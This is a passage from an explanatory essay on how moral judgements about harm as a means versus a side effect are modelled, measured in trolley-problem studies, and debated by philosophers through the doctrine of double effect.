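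A researcher can read each scenario and enter the 1 or 0 by hand, which is enough to measure how much the feature matters. But the researcher is then doing part of what the model should explain, since the participants also had to work out from a story that the man on the loop stops the boxcar.

Kim and colleagues wrote their table by hand and left for future work the question of how people infer abstract features from observations. They suggested using statistical methods to infer the features, and how many there are, from data. Such a method might identify a category like "infancy" from how people treat babies and pregnant women. But if its only input were Θ, it would have the same limit as the table.

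Hand-written features are also hard to extend to new subjects. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) applied Kim and colleagues' method to 20 dilemmas, on subjects ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. Redesigning the features was one of the biggest difficulties. The model became more accurate as Sivill added features, but only up to seven, and with eleven the estimation failed to converge. Sivill attributes this to sparse feature lists, in which most entries are zero for any one scenario. The result comes from a single small dataset, but it suggests that a modeller cannot just add a feature for every distinction that might matter.

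Sivill also tried using moral rules to adjust the model's weights. Participants in a driving simulation had rated general statements, such as whether protecting oneself should take priority over protecting others. Sivill used these ratings to shift the starting estimate of each person's weights. This version had the highest accuracy, 85.5%, although accuracy varied a lot between subsets of the data. The method can improve predictions when a rule concerns a feature the model already has, such as age, but it can't add a rule against using people because the model has no feature for that.

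### Scientific regret minimization

Philosophers had already identified means as a possible factor, so modellers know to consider it, but other factors may matter that nobody has thought of. Agrawal and colleagues developed a method for finding them, which they call scientific regret minimization. Researchers use a flexible model, which predicts well but is hard to interpret, to find where a simpler model goes wrong.

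They applied it to 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions about an empty car and two groups of pedestrians. Like Kim and colleagues' model, their simple model adds up a utility for each character. It also includes a penalty for a group that the car must swerve to save and another for a group crossing illegally. Its 22 weights are the same for everyone. The flexible model is a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters. Its input is 42 numbers that completely specify a scenario: 20 character counts for each side, the car's position and the crossing signal. The network gets essentially the same information as the simple model, but can combine it in ways that a sum cannot.

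The usual way to find a model's faults is to look at where it disagrees most with the data. In a huge dataset, this can be misleading. Let f be the true tendency of people to choose one side in a scenario, g the simple model's prediction, and y the recorded data, which equal f plus random noise with variance σ². Then:

average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

With many different scenarios, a few will have extreme noise, and these will be at the top of any list of the largest disagreements. Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare g with the network's prediction, f̂:

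average of (f̂ − g)² = average of [(f − g)² + 2(f − g)(f̂ − f) + (f̂ − f)²]

The last two terms come from the network's errors. If their sum averages less than σ², the network is a better guide to the simple model's faults than the data are. Nobody can check this directly, because f is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues assumed that the dataset was large enough once the network predicted new decisions better than the simple model.

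The largest disagreement with the data came in a scenario where a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. The data show 99.4% of 649 respondents choosing to kill the people, while the simple model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar scenarios, between 11.3% and 25.5% of respondents chose to kill the people, so the models were probably right. Chance alone is not a plausible explanation for the odd result, which Agrawal and colleagues call noise, because the sampling error for 649 independent answers is only about 1.5 percentage points. A recording fault or one visitor answering repeatedly seems more likely. The network gave the result little influence because it had also learned from the similar scenarios, but it might smooth away a real exception in the same way.

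Next, a researcher reads through the largest disagreements between the two models, looks for a pattern, adds a feature that captures it, and refits the simple model. In one such scenario, from an earlier conference paper by Agrawal and colleagues, a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. Respondents saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the simple model predicted 41.1%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in utility between the woman and the cat. Many of the other large errors also involved people and animals, so Agrawal and colleagues added a feature that favours the human side whenever a scenario sets humans against animals. They added a feature for old against young because of another group of errors.

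Both were among the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers built into the scenarios without telling respondents. Agrawal and colleagues also added the other four. In the second round they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and in the third and fourth they combined contrasts with the crossing signal and the car's position. They tested every model on scenarios kept out of its training data.

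| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Character utilities only | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Both (the starting model) | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| Round 1: six contrasts | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Round 2: finer contrasts | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |

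The area under the curve (AUC) is based on pairs of randomly chosen decisions, one that saved the left side and one that did not. It is the chance that the model gave the first decision a higher probability of saving the left side. Random guessing scores 0.5.

The four rounds added 12 correct predictions per 1,000 decisions. The gain was small overall because the starting model already handled most scenarios well, but it included large corrections to some kinds of scenario. Agrawal and colleagues also ran an automatic search, which did worse. They gave a standard statistical procedure 1,562 features, including two-way and three-way combinations of the original ones, and its accuracy never exceeded 0.759. Whether a scenario sets humans against animals depends on all the characters at once, so the procedure could not build that feature from combinations of two or three.

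The final model has about 200 weights, and some are no longer easy to interpret alone. For example, its weights for a dog (0.333) and a man (0.339) are almost equal, but most of the difference in how people value them now comes from a separate feature for humans against animals.

Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of the patterns they had found in new experiments, with about 2,000 online participants and predictions registered in advance. The first pattern was that people protect criminals less than other humans, even when the alternative is saving a dog. Participants saved the criminal less often than a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man in all 18 comparisons. For example, when the car was heading for a human who was crossing legally, they saved the criminal 65% of the time and the homeless man 88%.

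The second pattern concerned children who cross illegally. Under a weighted sum, adding an adult to both sides of a choice between a child and an old person should make no difference, because the two adults cancel out. But on the Moral Machine, respondents saved a boy crossing illegally in front of the car 64% of the time when he was alone and only 52% when a man was with him. The experiment found a significant difference in three of the four cases where Agrawal and colleagues expected one. However, their supplementary table, as labelled, shows participants saving the child's side more often when an adult is present. Either the column labels are swapped or the effect was reversed, so the experiment is weaker evidence for the pattern than the number of significant results suggests.

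The third pattern was about roads with no crossing signal. When a man was in the car's path and a woman was in the other lane, participants treated the man almost as if he were crossing illegally. They saved him 14% of the time, compared with an average of 25% across legal and illegal crossings. They did not treat a woman in the car's path this way. All eight predictions about this pattern held up.

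### Factors the scenarios never vary

The method found gaps in the starting model, but it cannot find a factor that is also missing from the network's inputs. The proof about equal features still applies, so the network makes the same prediction for any two scenarios with the same 42 inputs, even if people judge them differently. Adding a forty-third input for harm as a means would not help, because it would be 0 in all 15 million decisions.

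The close match between the final model and the network is therefore evidence that the model captures most of what the network learned from these scenarios, but it does not show that the model would work on the loop or footbridge cases. The conference paper discusses the contrast between flipping a switch and pushing a man, and its examples of moral principles include not using others as a means to an end. No such principle appears among the features Agrawal and colleagues found, but its absence is not evidence about whether people care about means, because the data would look the same whether or not they did.

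Researchers have since automated much of the search. *Automated scientific minimization of regret for cognitive modeling* describes a system that replaces the purpose-built network with Centaur, a general model of human behaviour, and uses a language model to propose the revisions. The paper tests the system on a non-moral task in which people choose between options with several attributes. A language model trained on text about trolley cases might well suggest a feature for whether someone is harmed as a means, even if nothing in the data pointed to it. To find out whether the feature improves predictions, researchers would still need people's judgements on scenarios where the outcome stays the same and the victim's role in the plan changes.

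## Evidence that means affect moral judgement

Psychologists have run about a hundred studies comparing harm as a means with harm as a side effect, many of them using trolley problems. People usually object more when the harm is a means, but the difference is far smaller than the gap between their judgements of the switch and footbridge cases. Most of that gap appears only when the agent pushes someone.

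### Matched pairs

In 2006, Cushman and colleagues tested 18 matched pairs of scenarios on the Moral Sense Test, a Harvard website. In one pair, Evan drops a man in front of a boxcar to slow it, while Dennis drops a man only as a side effect. They analysed ratings from 332 volunteers, who were 37 years old on average and a quarter of whom had studied moral philosophy. Each volunteer rated 32 scenarios on a scale from "Forbidden" to "Obligatory".

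In all six pairs that contrasted means with side effects, the volunteers rated the harm as less permissible when it was a means, by an average of 0.46 points on the seven-point scale. A pair labelled "burning" accounts for much of this average, with a difference of 1.12. The differences for the other five range from 0.24 to 0.50. The average difference was about the same for contact (0.47) and nearly twice as large for action versus omission (0.89).

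People who rate both scenarios in a pair may notice the contrast and adjust their second answer to fit the first. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, avoided this by comparing different people and using only the first scenario each person saw. In one scenario, Ned can divert a runaway train onto a side track, where it will hit a heavy man and slow down, giving five people time to escape. Oscar faces the same choice, except that the man is standing in front of a heavy object that will slow the train. Of the 2,612 people who judged one of these scenarios first, 56% of those who judged Ned's case found throwing the switch permissible, compared with 72% of those who judged Oscar's.

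In the same study, 89% of participants judged it permissible for a passenger called Denise to turn a train onto one person, and 11% judged it permissible for Frank to shove a heavy man off a footbridge. The gap is 78 points, but Frank also touches his victim and exposes him to a danger that was not heading his way. The cases of Ned and Oscar differ in neither respect, and the gap between them is 16 points.

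Hauser and colleagues found the gap, which was 16 points overall, in all 16 subgroups that were large enough to test, including men, women, Catholics, Protestants and people with no religion. It was 25 points among people who had studied moral philosophy and 13 points among the rest. They detected no significant effect of philosophical training, but they tested for it only in people who judged both scenarios in one session, and only 5.8% of those gave different verdicts. The sample came from 120 countries but was overwhelmingly American, so it is weak evidence about other societies.

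Other researchers have had mixed results with almost the same comparison. *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (Feltz and May, 2017) lists three further studies that asked a yes-or-no question about the loop case, with and without a heavy object behind the victim. Mikhail found that 48% of people approved when the death was a means and 62% when it was a side effect. Zimmerman found 89% approval for both versions, and May found 77%. Feltz and May think studies like the last two were probably too small. Hauser and colleagues calculated that a study needs 224 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as theirs.

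### The same order in 42 countries

Awad and colleagues collected answers from 70,000 people between June 2017 and March 2019. Each participant judged the switch, loop and footbridge cases in random order. The analysis covered 42 countries, each with at least 200 participants. In every country, more people chose to act in the switch case than in the loop case, and more in the loop case than in the footbridge case.

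The average gap between switch and loop was nine percentage points. It varied a good deal among countries with small samples, but the variation faded as the samples grew, which suggests that the true gap is similar everywhere. The gap between loop and footbridge was about twice as large, and it varied even more among countries with large samples, so people's reactions to pushing someone probably depend on culture.

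Small samples left room for doubt in an earlier project, Many Labs 2. According to Awad and colleagues' summary, people in 11 of 19 countries were significantly more willing to act in the switch case than in the loop case. In six other countries, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. The two countries with the opposite pattern typically had only 39 participants per scenario.

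The survey measures the effect of means less cleanly than the Ned and Oscar cases do. The switch and loop cases also differ in the shape of the track, and Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to decide whether the death on the loop is intended or merely foreseen. The participants were volunteers on a website that had spread online. Of the about 20,000 who gave demographic information, three-quarters were men, three-quarters were under 32, and 73% had been to college.

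The share of people who would push the man varies much more between studies than the order of the cases does. It was 11% among Hauser and colleagues' participants in 2003 and 2004, and 51% in the average country in Awad and colleagues' survey. The two studies asked different questions of different people. Awad and colleagues also cite evidence that younger generations accept this kind of sacrifice more readily. A model fitted to one of these samples could therefore rank the three cases correctly in the other but get the percentages badly wrong.

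### Contact and personal force

In their first two experiments, Greene and colleagues found that personal force affects judgements separately from touch and closeness. In two more experiments, they varied personal force and intention independently, so an agent might use personal force with or without needing the victim's death.

The two factors interacted, in that personal force made people's judgements harsher only when the harm was a means. As the researchers put it, "something special happens when intention and personal force co-occur". The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, reports that students judged the agent, Joe, less harshly if he knocked the victim off the bridge by accident while running to a switch, or if he used the victim to stop the trolley but killed him by diverting it with a switch.

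Feltz and May calculated the size of these effects using the standardized mean difference, which is the gap between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. In Greene and colleagues' data, the difference between means and side effects was 0.58 with contact (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.91) and −0.02 without it (−0.30 to 0.26). The second interval includes small effects, so it is consistent with the modest differences that Cushman and colleagues found between agents who only pull levers.

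An interaction is a problem for a model that only adds up features. With the weights that fitted the three trolley cases, −0.51 for harm as a means and −0.90 for personal force, the model would give Joe's accidental collision the full −0.90 penalty, although people hardly seem to mind it. One solution is to apply the personal-force weight to the product of the two features, which is 1 only when the agent uses personal force on someone he needs to harm.

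Physical contact may not follow the same rule as personal force. In one of Cushman and colleagues' contact pairs, "foreseen burning", the harm was a side effect, but people still rated the action 0.37 points less permissible when the agent touched the victim.

*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma in Eastern, Southern and Western countries in a culturally diverse sample* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated Greene and colleagues' experiments in 45 countries. It found an effect of personal force in Eastern, Southern and Western countries. The interaction between personal force and intention was clear in the Western countries, but in the Eastern and Southern countries the evidence for it depended on which participants were excluded.

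### The meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies and gives more weight to the precise ones. Feltz and May conducted one on 101 studies with 24,058 participants, which they found by searching the literature and asking other researchers for unpublished data. Each study had to compare a bad outcome brought about as a means with one brought about as a side effect. Participants also had to judge what someone should do or whether an action was wrong, which ruled out studies of blame and punishment.

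The studies measured judgements in ways that cannot be averaged together, so Feltz and May analysed them in three separate groups. The table gives their estimates with 95% confidence intervals. "With contact" means the agent touches the victim in the means version but not in the side-effect version.

| Type of study | Studies | Overall | With contact | Without contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings, different people judge each version (standardized mean difference) | 40 | 0.87 (0.67 to 1.06) | 0.99 (0.79 to 1.20) | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.80) |
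| Ratings, the same people judge both versions (standardized mean change) | 31 | 0.57 (0.44 to 0.69) | 0.71 (0.59 to 0.83) | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) |
| Yes-or-no verdicts (log odds ratio) | 30 | 1.59 (1.15 to 2.02) | about 1.97 (1.50 to 2.45) | 0.78 (0.13 to 1.44) |

If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.87 means that the average person judging the side-effect version is more approving than 81% of those judging the means version. Without contact, the figure falls to 66%. It would be 50% if there were no effect.

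The log odds ratio of 1.97 is a correction. The paper reports 2.97, which lies outside its own confidence interval, and a corresponding odds ratio of 19.48. The interval and the test statistic both fit 1.97, which gives an odds ratio of about 7. Without contact, the odds ratio is 2.18. At that ratio, if 56% of people approve of a harm as a means, about 74% would approve of the same harm as a side effect, which is close to what Hauser and colleagues found for Ned and Oscar.

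In their abstract, Feltz and May report "an overall small difference" but, oddly, give 0.87 as the first measure of it. By the usual convention, a standardized mean difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. They never explain why they chose the word "small", and they call the same figure "moderately sized" in the results and the overall effect "medium to large" in the discussion. They may have been thinking of the difference that remains without contact, which is fairly described as small. They began the project partly because differences looked so slight in scenarios without pushing.

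Feltz and May conclude that personal contact increases the effect of means. A simpler explanation could be that some of the extra effect comes from contact alone. In the studies with contact, only the means version involves touching, so the estimate of 0.99 compares a harm that is both a means and hands-on with a harm that is neither. Separating the two effects requires a design like Greene and colleagues', which includes hands-on harm as a side effect.

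The estimates without contact are less open to this objection. All three confidence intervals exclude zero, although the one for ratings by different people barely does. Feltz and May found no sign that researchers had left null results unpublished. For studies in which the same people judged both versions, Feltz and May had to assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two ratings because nobody had reported it, and this assumption affects how precise the estimates are.

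Results vary widely between studies. Among the 40 studies in the top row, the estimates range from −0.87, where people preferred harm as a means, to 2.52. Feltz and May attribute 92% of the variation to real differences between studies rather than to chance, and contact explains only part of that variation.

A small average effect could also hide a split between people. Feltz and May point out that if half the population had an effect of 1 and the other half had none, the average would be about 0.5. Hauser and colleagues recontacted people who had judged only one of the two scenarios, and had called Ned's action impermissible or Oscar's permissible, and showed them the other scenario an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 33% allowed Oscar's action but not Ned's. But some of them may just have been inconsistent over time, and the design cannot show how many because it left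 out everyone whose first answer ruled out the expected pattern.

### Would the plan work?

Ned's plan relies on a man's body to slow the train, while Oscar's relies on a heavy object. A participant who doubts that a body could slow a train has a reason to object to Ned's action that is unrelated to using people. Some of Hauser and colleagues' participants expressed this doubt when explaining their verdicts, and others assumed that the five would hear the train and get away.

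Even mild doubt that a body would stop the train could matter. Suppose someone cares only about the number of lives but thinks the body has a 70% chance of stopping the train. The expected balance of lives is then 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5 instead of 4. In the formula that counts only lives, this lowers the probability of finding the action permissible from 0.77 to 0.68. That nine-percentage-point drop is as large as the average gap between switch and loop in the 42-country survey.

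Awad and colleagues gave participants less reason to doubt the physics by showing a picture of each outcome and stating that the boxcar would "grind to a halt", though participants could still disbelieve them. Greene and colleagues went further by introducing a way to control for people's real-world expectations when a dilemma may seem unrealistic. They found the interaction between personal force and intention in the experiments that used this control, so doubts about the physics are a less likely explanation for that result. Neither Cushman and colleagues nor Hauser and colleagues had a comparable control for the ratings themselves.

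Another way to avoid the problem is to use cases that don't involve trolleys. In one example from Feltz and May's paper, bleach is spreading towards five rare books. Many people find it more acceptable to divert the bleach so that it ruins one other book than to use somebody's book to divert it. Several experiments on property damage, pollution and similar harms have found a difference between means and side effects without any contact, but it can be very small. In two studies by DeScioli and colleagues, the standardized changes were 0.14 and 0.16. Feltz and May had too few studies of this kind to test whether the type of harm makes a difference.

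People may also not draw the distinction in some of the real cases where philosophers and doctors use it most. Feltz and May describe a series of experiments on euthanasia in which people judged a patient's death no differently when it was a means than when it was a foreseen side effect. Their judgements depended instead on whether the patient had asked to die.

### Intention outside morality

Cushman and Young investigated why means affect people's moral judgements. People may see the agent as having caused the harm to a greater degree, or as having intended it more.

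Asking people about the trolley cases would not settle this, because moral disapproval changes how people judge causes and intentions. In an earlier experiment by Alicke, people held a speeding driver more responsible for a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Cushman and Young therefore rewrote the scenarios from the 2006 study so that nothing important was at stake. In one of the original scenarios, a driver rushing five dying people to hospital knocks a climber off the road. In the new version, he is trying to get to the theatre on time and knocks a rock off the road.

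Forty people took part, half judging the original scenarios and half the harmless ones. They rated how far the agent had caused and intended each event, from 1 ("very much") to 7 ("not at all"). In the harmless scenarios, people judged means to be more intended than side effects, with average ratings of 2.88 and 4.03, a standardized difference of 0.90. The causation ratings were almost identical (2.71 and 2.66). People also found all the actions about equally permissible, so moral disapproval cannot have caused the difference in perceived intention. Contact did not make events seem more intended in the harmless scenarios, so perceived intention probably does not explain why people object to touching.

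Each group had only 20 people, and the experiment does not show that perceived intention affects moral judgement. To test this, Cushman and Young ran a second experiment with 500 people, using four stories that included the one about the burglar and the barrel. They varied whether the injury was a means and whether the agent harmed someone on purpose, tried to and failed, or did so by accident. An accidental injury might still help the burglar get away, but he did not plan it. Participants rated how wrong the behaviour was, from 1 to 7.

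| Kind of harm | Means | Side effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate and successful | 5.75 | 5.44 | 0.31 |
| Attempted, but nobody hurt | 5.34 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Accidental | 2.37 | 2.76 | −0.39 |

The usual difference between means and side effects persisted when an attempt failed and nobody was hurt, but disappeared when the harm was accidental. This would be expected if the distinction works through intention, which is present in a failed attempt but not in an accident. Accidental means were judged slightly better than accidental side effects, which Cushman and Young did not predict. The difference for successful harm was also small, perhaps because these agents were acting selfishly instead of trying to save five people.

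### Whether people can state the distinction

After participants in the 2006 study gave their ratings, Cushman and colleagues showed them some of the pairs they had judged in line with one of the three distinctions and asked them to explain the difference. Two coders, one of them Cushman, classified 526 answers. An answer counted as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference that could account for the ratings, even if it was not the intended one. Some answers fell into more than one category.

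| Answer | Action or omission | Means or side effect | Contact or no contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a sufficient reason | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Gave a reason that did not fit their ratings | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Said they were unsure how to explain it | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Added facts to the story or blamed a mistake | 10% | 29% | 32% |

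People could usually explain why they had treated an action as worse than an omission, but most could not explain their ratings of means and side effects. Many who noticed that contact had swayed them did not defend its influence. One participant felt "fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive than the man-pushing".

The coders knew what the research was about, and they agreed poorly on which reasons failed to fit the ratings, so the 16% is the least reliable figure in the column for means. They agreed much better on which reasons were sufficient. The gap between distinctions remained when Cushman and colleagues controlled for how strongly people had distinguished the two scenarios.

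Hauser and colleagues got a similar result for Ned and Oscar, though from very few people. Of the 68 participants who allowed Oscar's action and not Ned's, 45 left the explanation blank or added assumptions to the story, according to at least one coder. Only three of the other 23 gave a reason that could account for their verdicts. The cases of Denise and Frank differ in more ways, and 30% of the 330 usable explanations for them could account for the verdicts. The figure was 41% among people who had read moral philosophy and 27% among those who had not.

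## Arguments over whether means matter morally

Philosophers have looked for a justification for the distinction that most of Cushman and colleagues' participants could not explain, and some have concluded that there is none.

### The doctrine of double effect

The doctrine of double effect is the principle that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible where intending the same harm would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* credits the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas with introducing it. Aquinas argued that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence, provided that he does not intend to kill him and uses no more force than he needs. Later Catholic writers turned the idea into a test. A person may perform an act with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

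1. The act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect does not produce the good effect.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Flipping the switch meets all four requirements, but pushing the large person off the footbridge does not, because his collision with the boxcar is what saves the five. Because the good effect must be important enough, people cannot excuse a harm just by saying they did not intend it. A doctor may not, for example, treat the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the death would be a side effect.

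Traditional Catholic versions of the doctrine of double effect absolutely forbid killing an innocent person as a means. A weaker, secular version requires only a stronger justification for harm as a means than for the same harm as a side effect. Under this version, saving five people might justify causing a death as a side effect, but killing someone as a means might require saving fifty.

Supporters usually defend the doctrine with pairs of cases. In one pair, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target and foresees that the same number of civilians will die. Many people condemn only the terror bomber. The argument from such cases has three premises:

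1. Two acts with equal outcomes can differ in permissibility.
2. The best explanation of the difference is that only one of the agents uses the victim as a means.
3. People's considered judgements about such cases are evidence about what is permissible.

If all three are true, we have reason to believe that using a victim as a means makes an act harder to justify.

### Equal outcomes, different verdicts

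Foot compared two medical decisions. In one, a patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a scarce drug, but five others arrive who could each survive on a fifth of it. Foot thought the doctors should save the five and let the one patient die. In the other, doctors could save several people by killing someone and making a serum from the body. She thought this would be wrong. Elizabeth Anscombe, in a reply printed after Foot's article, denied that the doctors have to save the five, since none of them would be wronged if the drug went to someone else who needed it. But she did not think it wrong to save them, so her objection does not undermine Foot's contrast with killing for the serum.

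Thomson described a surgeon with five dying patients who need organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up and refuses to give up his life for them. Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not cut him up, although they had all said the driver may turn the trolley.

Someone who believes that only consequences matter could accept that the surgeon may operate, or could look for a hidden difference in the outcomes, such as patients losing trust in hospitals. In the case of the judge who has an innocent man executed to calm a mob, Foot considered the similar reply that the execution would also corrupt justice. She removed that harm by imagining a private individual who kills the man and passes him off as the criminal, and she found the idea just as horrifying. She also treated the deaths of the innocent man and the man on the tram track as certain, because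 any chance that the man on the track might escape would make the expected outcomes unequal.

The switch and footbridge cases are a disputed example of this contrast. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson changed her mind in 2008 and argued that a bystander must not turn the trolley. On that view, acting is wrong in both the switch and footbridge cases, although the driver and surgeon cases still differ in permissibility. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a later paper, argues that her new position is mistaken.

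### Competing explanations

Foot did not think the doctrine explains these verdicts. In her main counterexample, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but the process will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who cannot be moved. His death would be a side effect and would help no one, so the four conditions seem to allow the hospital to make the gas. Foot nevertheless thought this would be as hard to defend as other ways of injuring one person to help others.

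She proposed that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge and the hospital would injure one person to help others, which is much harder to justify. The gas case shows that a harm can be impermissible even when it is a side effect and is smaller than the harm the act prevents. It does not show that means are irrelevant, because an act can be wrong for more than one reason.

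Foot's proposal counts against flipping the switch in the bystander case. If the bystander leaves the switch alone, he injures nobody and merely lets five people die, so flipping it would mean injuring one person to help five. Yet Thomson in 1985 thought flipping the switch was permissible, and most people in surveys agree.

Thomson used the loop case against explanations based on using people. Her argument runs as follows:

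1. The bystander may turn the trolley in the ordinary switch case.
2. An extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference.
3. He may therefore turn it in the loop case too.
4. In the loop case, he needs the one person's body just as the surgeon needs the young man's.
5. Needing someone's body therefore cannot explain why the surgeon may not operate.

The claim about the track is the easiest to challenge. The extra track changes what stops the trolley, and supporters of the doctrine think this matters. Thomson reported that some people feel more discomfort about the loop case, and surveys have since found slightly lower approval for it. A supporter of the weaker doctrine could say that turning the trolley is harder to justify in the loop case, but that saving five lives still justifies it. They would then have to explain why saving five lives does not justify pushing the man in the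 footbridge case, where the victim is also a means. One possible reason is that the man on the bridge is safe until someone pushes him, while the person on the side track in Thomson's version of the loop is not safe even if nobody turns the trolley, because it would come round and kill him if the bodies of the five did not stop it first.

Thomson's own explanation was that the bystander both redirects an existing threat from five people to one and avoids infringing any serious right of that one person. She thought, for example, that people may deflect poisonous fumes from a room of five towards a room of one, but may not stop a ceiling from falling on five by running a machine that releases new fumes into the room of one. Someone who pushes a man off the footbridge also redirects the threat, but the push infringes a right of his even if the fall does no harm.

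Rights also explain some cases where the victim is not a means. Thomson imagined a mayor who has invited hospital patients to picnic on a disused track and guaranteed that no trolley will ever use it. She thought it was clear that the mayor may not divert a trolley onto a patient there, even to save five workmen, and was surprised that some people disagreed. She also admitted that she did not clearly see why redirecting a threat should be permissible when creating a new one is not.

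*The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) describes the philosopher Frances Kamm's counterexample to the part of Thomson's explanation that forbids creating a new threat. Five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. Someone can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will then hit and kill a bystander. Thomson's explanation forbids this because the turntable is a new threat, but Kamm thinks it is permissible. The doctrine of double effect also permits it, since the five would be just as safe if the bystander were not there. But the doctrine seems to allow the hospital to make its gas too, which is a counterexample to the doctrine. Berker notes that philosophers have found awkward cases for nearly every principle in this debate. That weakens the claim that the victim's role as a means is the best explanation, though it remains a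 plausible part of one.

### The closeness problem

Even if it is wrong to intend harm as a means, an agent can describe his means so narrowly that it includes no harm. The man on the footbridge could say he intends only for the large person to stop the boxcar, not for him to die. He might add that he would be delighted if the large person survived, since the five would still be safe.

Foot's potholers offer the same excuse for using their dynamite. That excuse also creates a problem for one of the doctrine's traditional uses. Catholic teaching forbade doctors to crush a fetus's skull during labour to save the mother, because they would be intending its death. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the death itself does nothing to save her. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) explains how Jonathan Bennett took the argument further. A terror bomber does not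 strictly need dead civilians, because her plan would work just as well if they only seemed dead until the war ended. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) warns that the traditional doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive" if intended means are this narrow.

The usual reply is that anything close enough to the intended event also counts as intended, but there is no agreed measure of closeness. Certainty cannot be the measure, because the death in the switch case is as certain as the death in the footbridge case.

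Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tried to avoid the problem by changing what the agent has to intend. His version counts against harmful direct agency, in which an agent deliberately involves people in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they come to harm at least partly as a result. The harm itself does not have to be useful or intended. The man on the footbridge intends the large person's collision with the boxcar because it serves his purpose, and the collision kills the large person, so this is harmful direct agency whether or not he also intended the death. The loop case also involves direct agency, but the switch case does not. Quinn does not prohibit harm through direct agency absolutely, but he requires a greater benefit to justify it than to justify harm through indirect agency.

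Fischer and colleagues argue that the definition is too broad. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library without Sam watching. He lures Sam away with a false story about music at a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose, and Sam died as a result, but Jack hardly resembles a terror bomber.

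Quinn could require the harm to come from the exact feature that served the agent's purpose. This would excuse Jack, since he needed Sam to be out of the library and Sam died because of the drive. But it would also excuse Bennett's terror bomber, who needed only the appearance of death, so the question of closeness returns. A simpler repair is to count only harm that the agent foresees, which excludes Jack's case but still covers the bomber and the man on the footbridge. Fischer and colleagues consider a version with this restriction, though they also reject Quinn's doctrine on moral grounds. *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (Nelkin and Rickless, 2014) defends a version that includes foresight.

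### Treating someone merely as a means

Defining direct agency does not explain why it is worse. Many philosophers turn to Immanuel Kant, who wrote that people must treat humanity "always as an end and never as a means only". The word "only" matters because passengers use taxi drivers as a means every day without wronging them. Most people admire a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield his comrades, but someone who shoves him onto it uses his body in the same way without his consent.

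Lack of consent alone cannot distinguish the trolley cases, because the person on the side track has not agreed to die either. The Kantian objection therefore has to be that someone is used without consent. Thomson agreed that the surgeon uses the young man, but asked what using someone means and why it is wrong. She suspected the answer would depend on people's rights, in which case the idea of using someone could not replace an account of those rights.

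Quinn answers that direct agency adds to the harm an offensive presumption that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. The man at the switch would be glad to find the side track empty, whereas the man on the footbridge plans to use another person's body to stop the trolley. This reason for treating the two deaths differently does not depend on how close death is to the intended event.

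In *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, Reibetanz (1998) objects that the same presumption can lie behind acts that seem permissible. If the presumption makes an act wrong, these acts would also be wrong whenever someone performs them because of it.

### Judging the agent or the act

Suppose two bystanders at identical switches each divert a boxcar away from five people and onto a side track, where it kills one person. The first does so to save the five. The second does not care about the five and does so because he will inherit money from the person on the side track. Only the second intends the death as a means. He is clearly a worse person than the first, but it would be strange to tell him that he must let five people die because his motive is bad.

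In 2008 the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an agent's intention cannot make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his view, the intention can only reveal a fault in how the agent reasoned. If Scanlon is right, supporters of the doctrine of double effect have mistaken a judgement about agents for a judgement about acts.

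One reply to Scanlon's objection preserves the contrast between the switch and footbridge cases by defining means by the justification for an act instead of the agent's motive. Saving the five can justify flipping the switch, and it requires nothing from the person on the side track. Even the greedy bystander has this justification, although he ignores it. But any justification for Foot's judge to execute the innocent man relies on his death to calm the mob, and any justification for pushing the large person relies on that person's collision with the boxcar.

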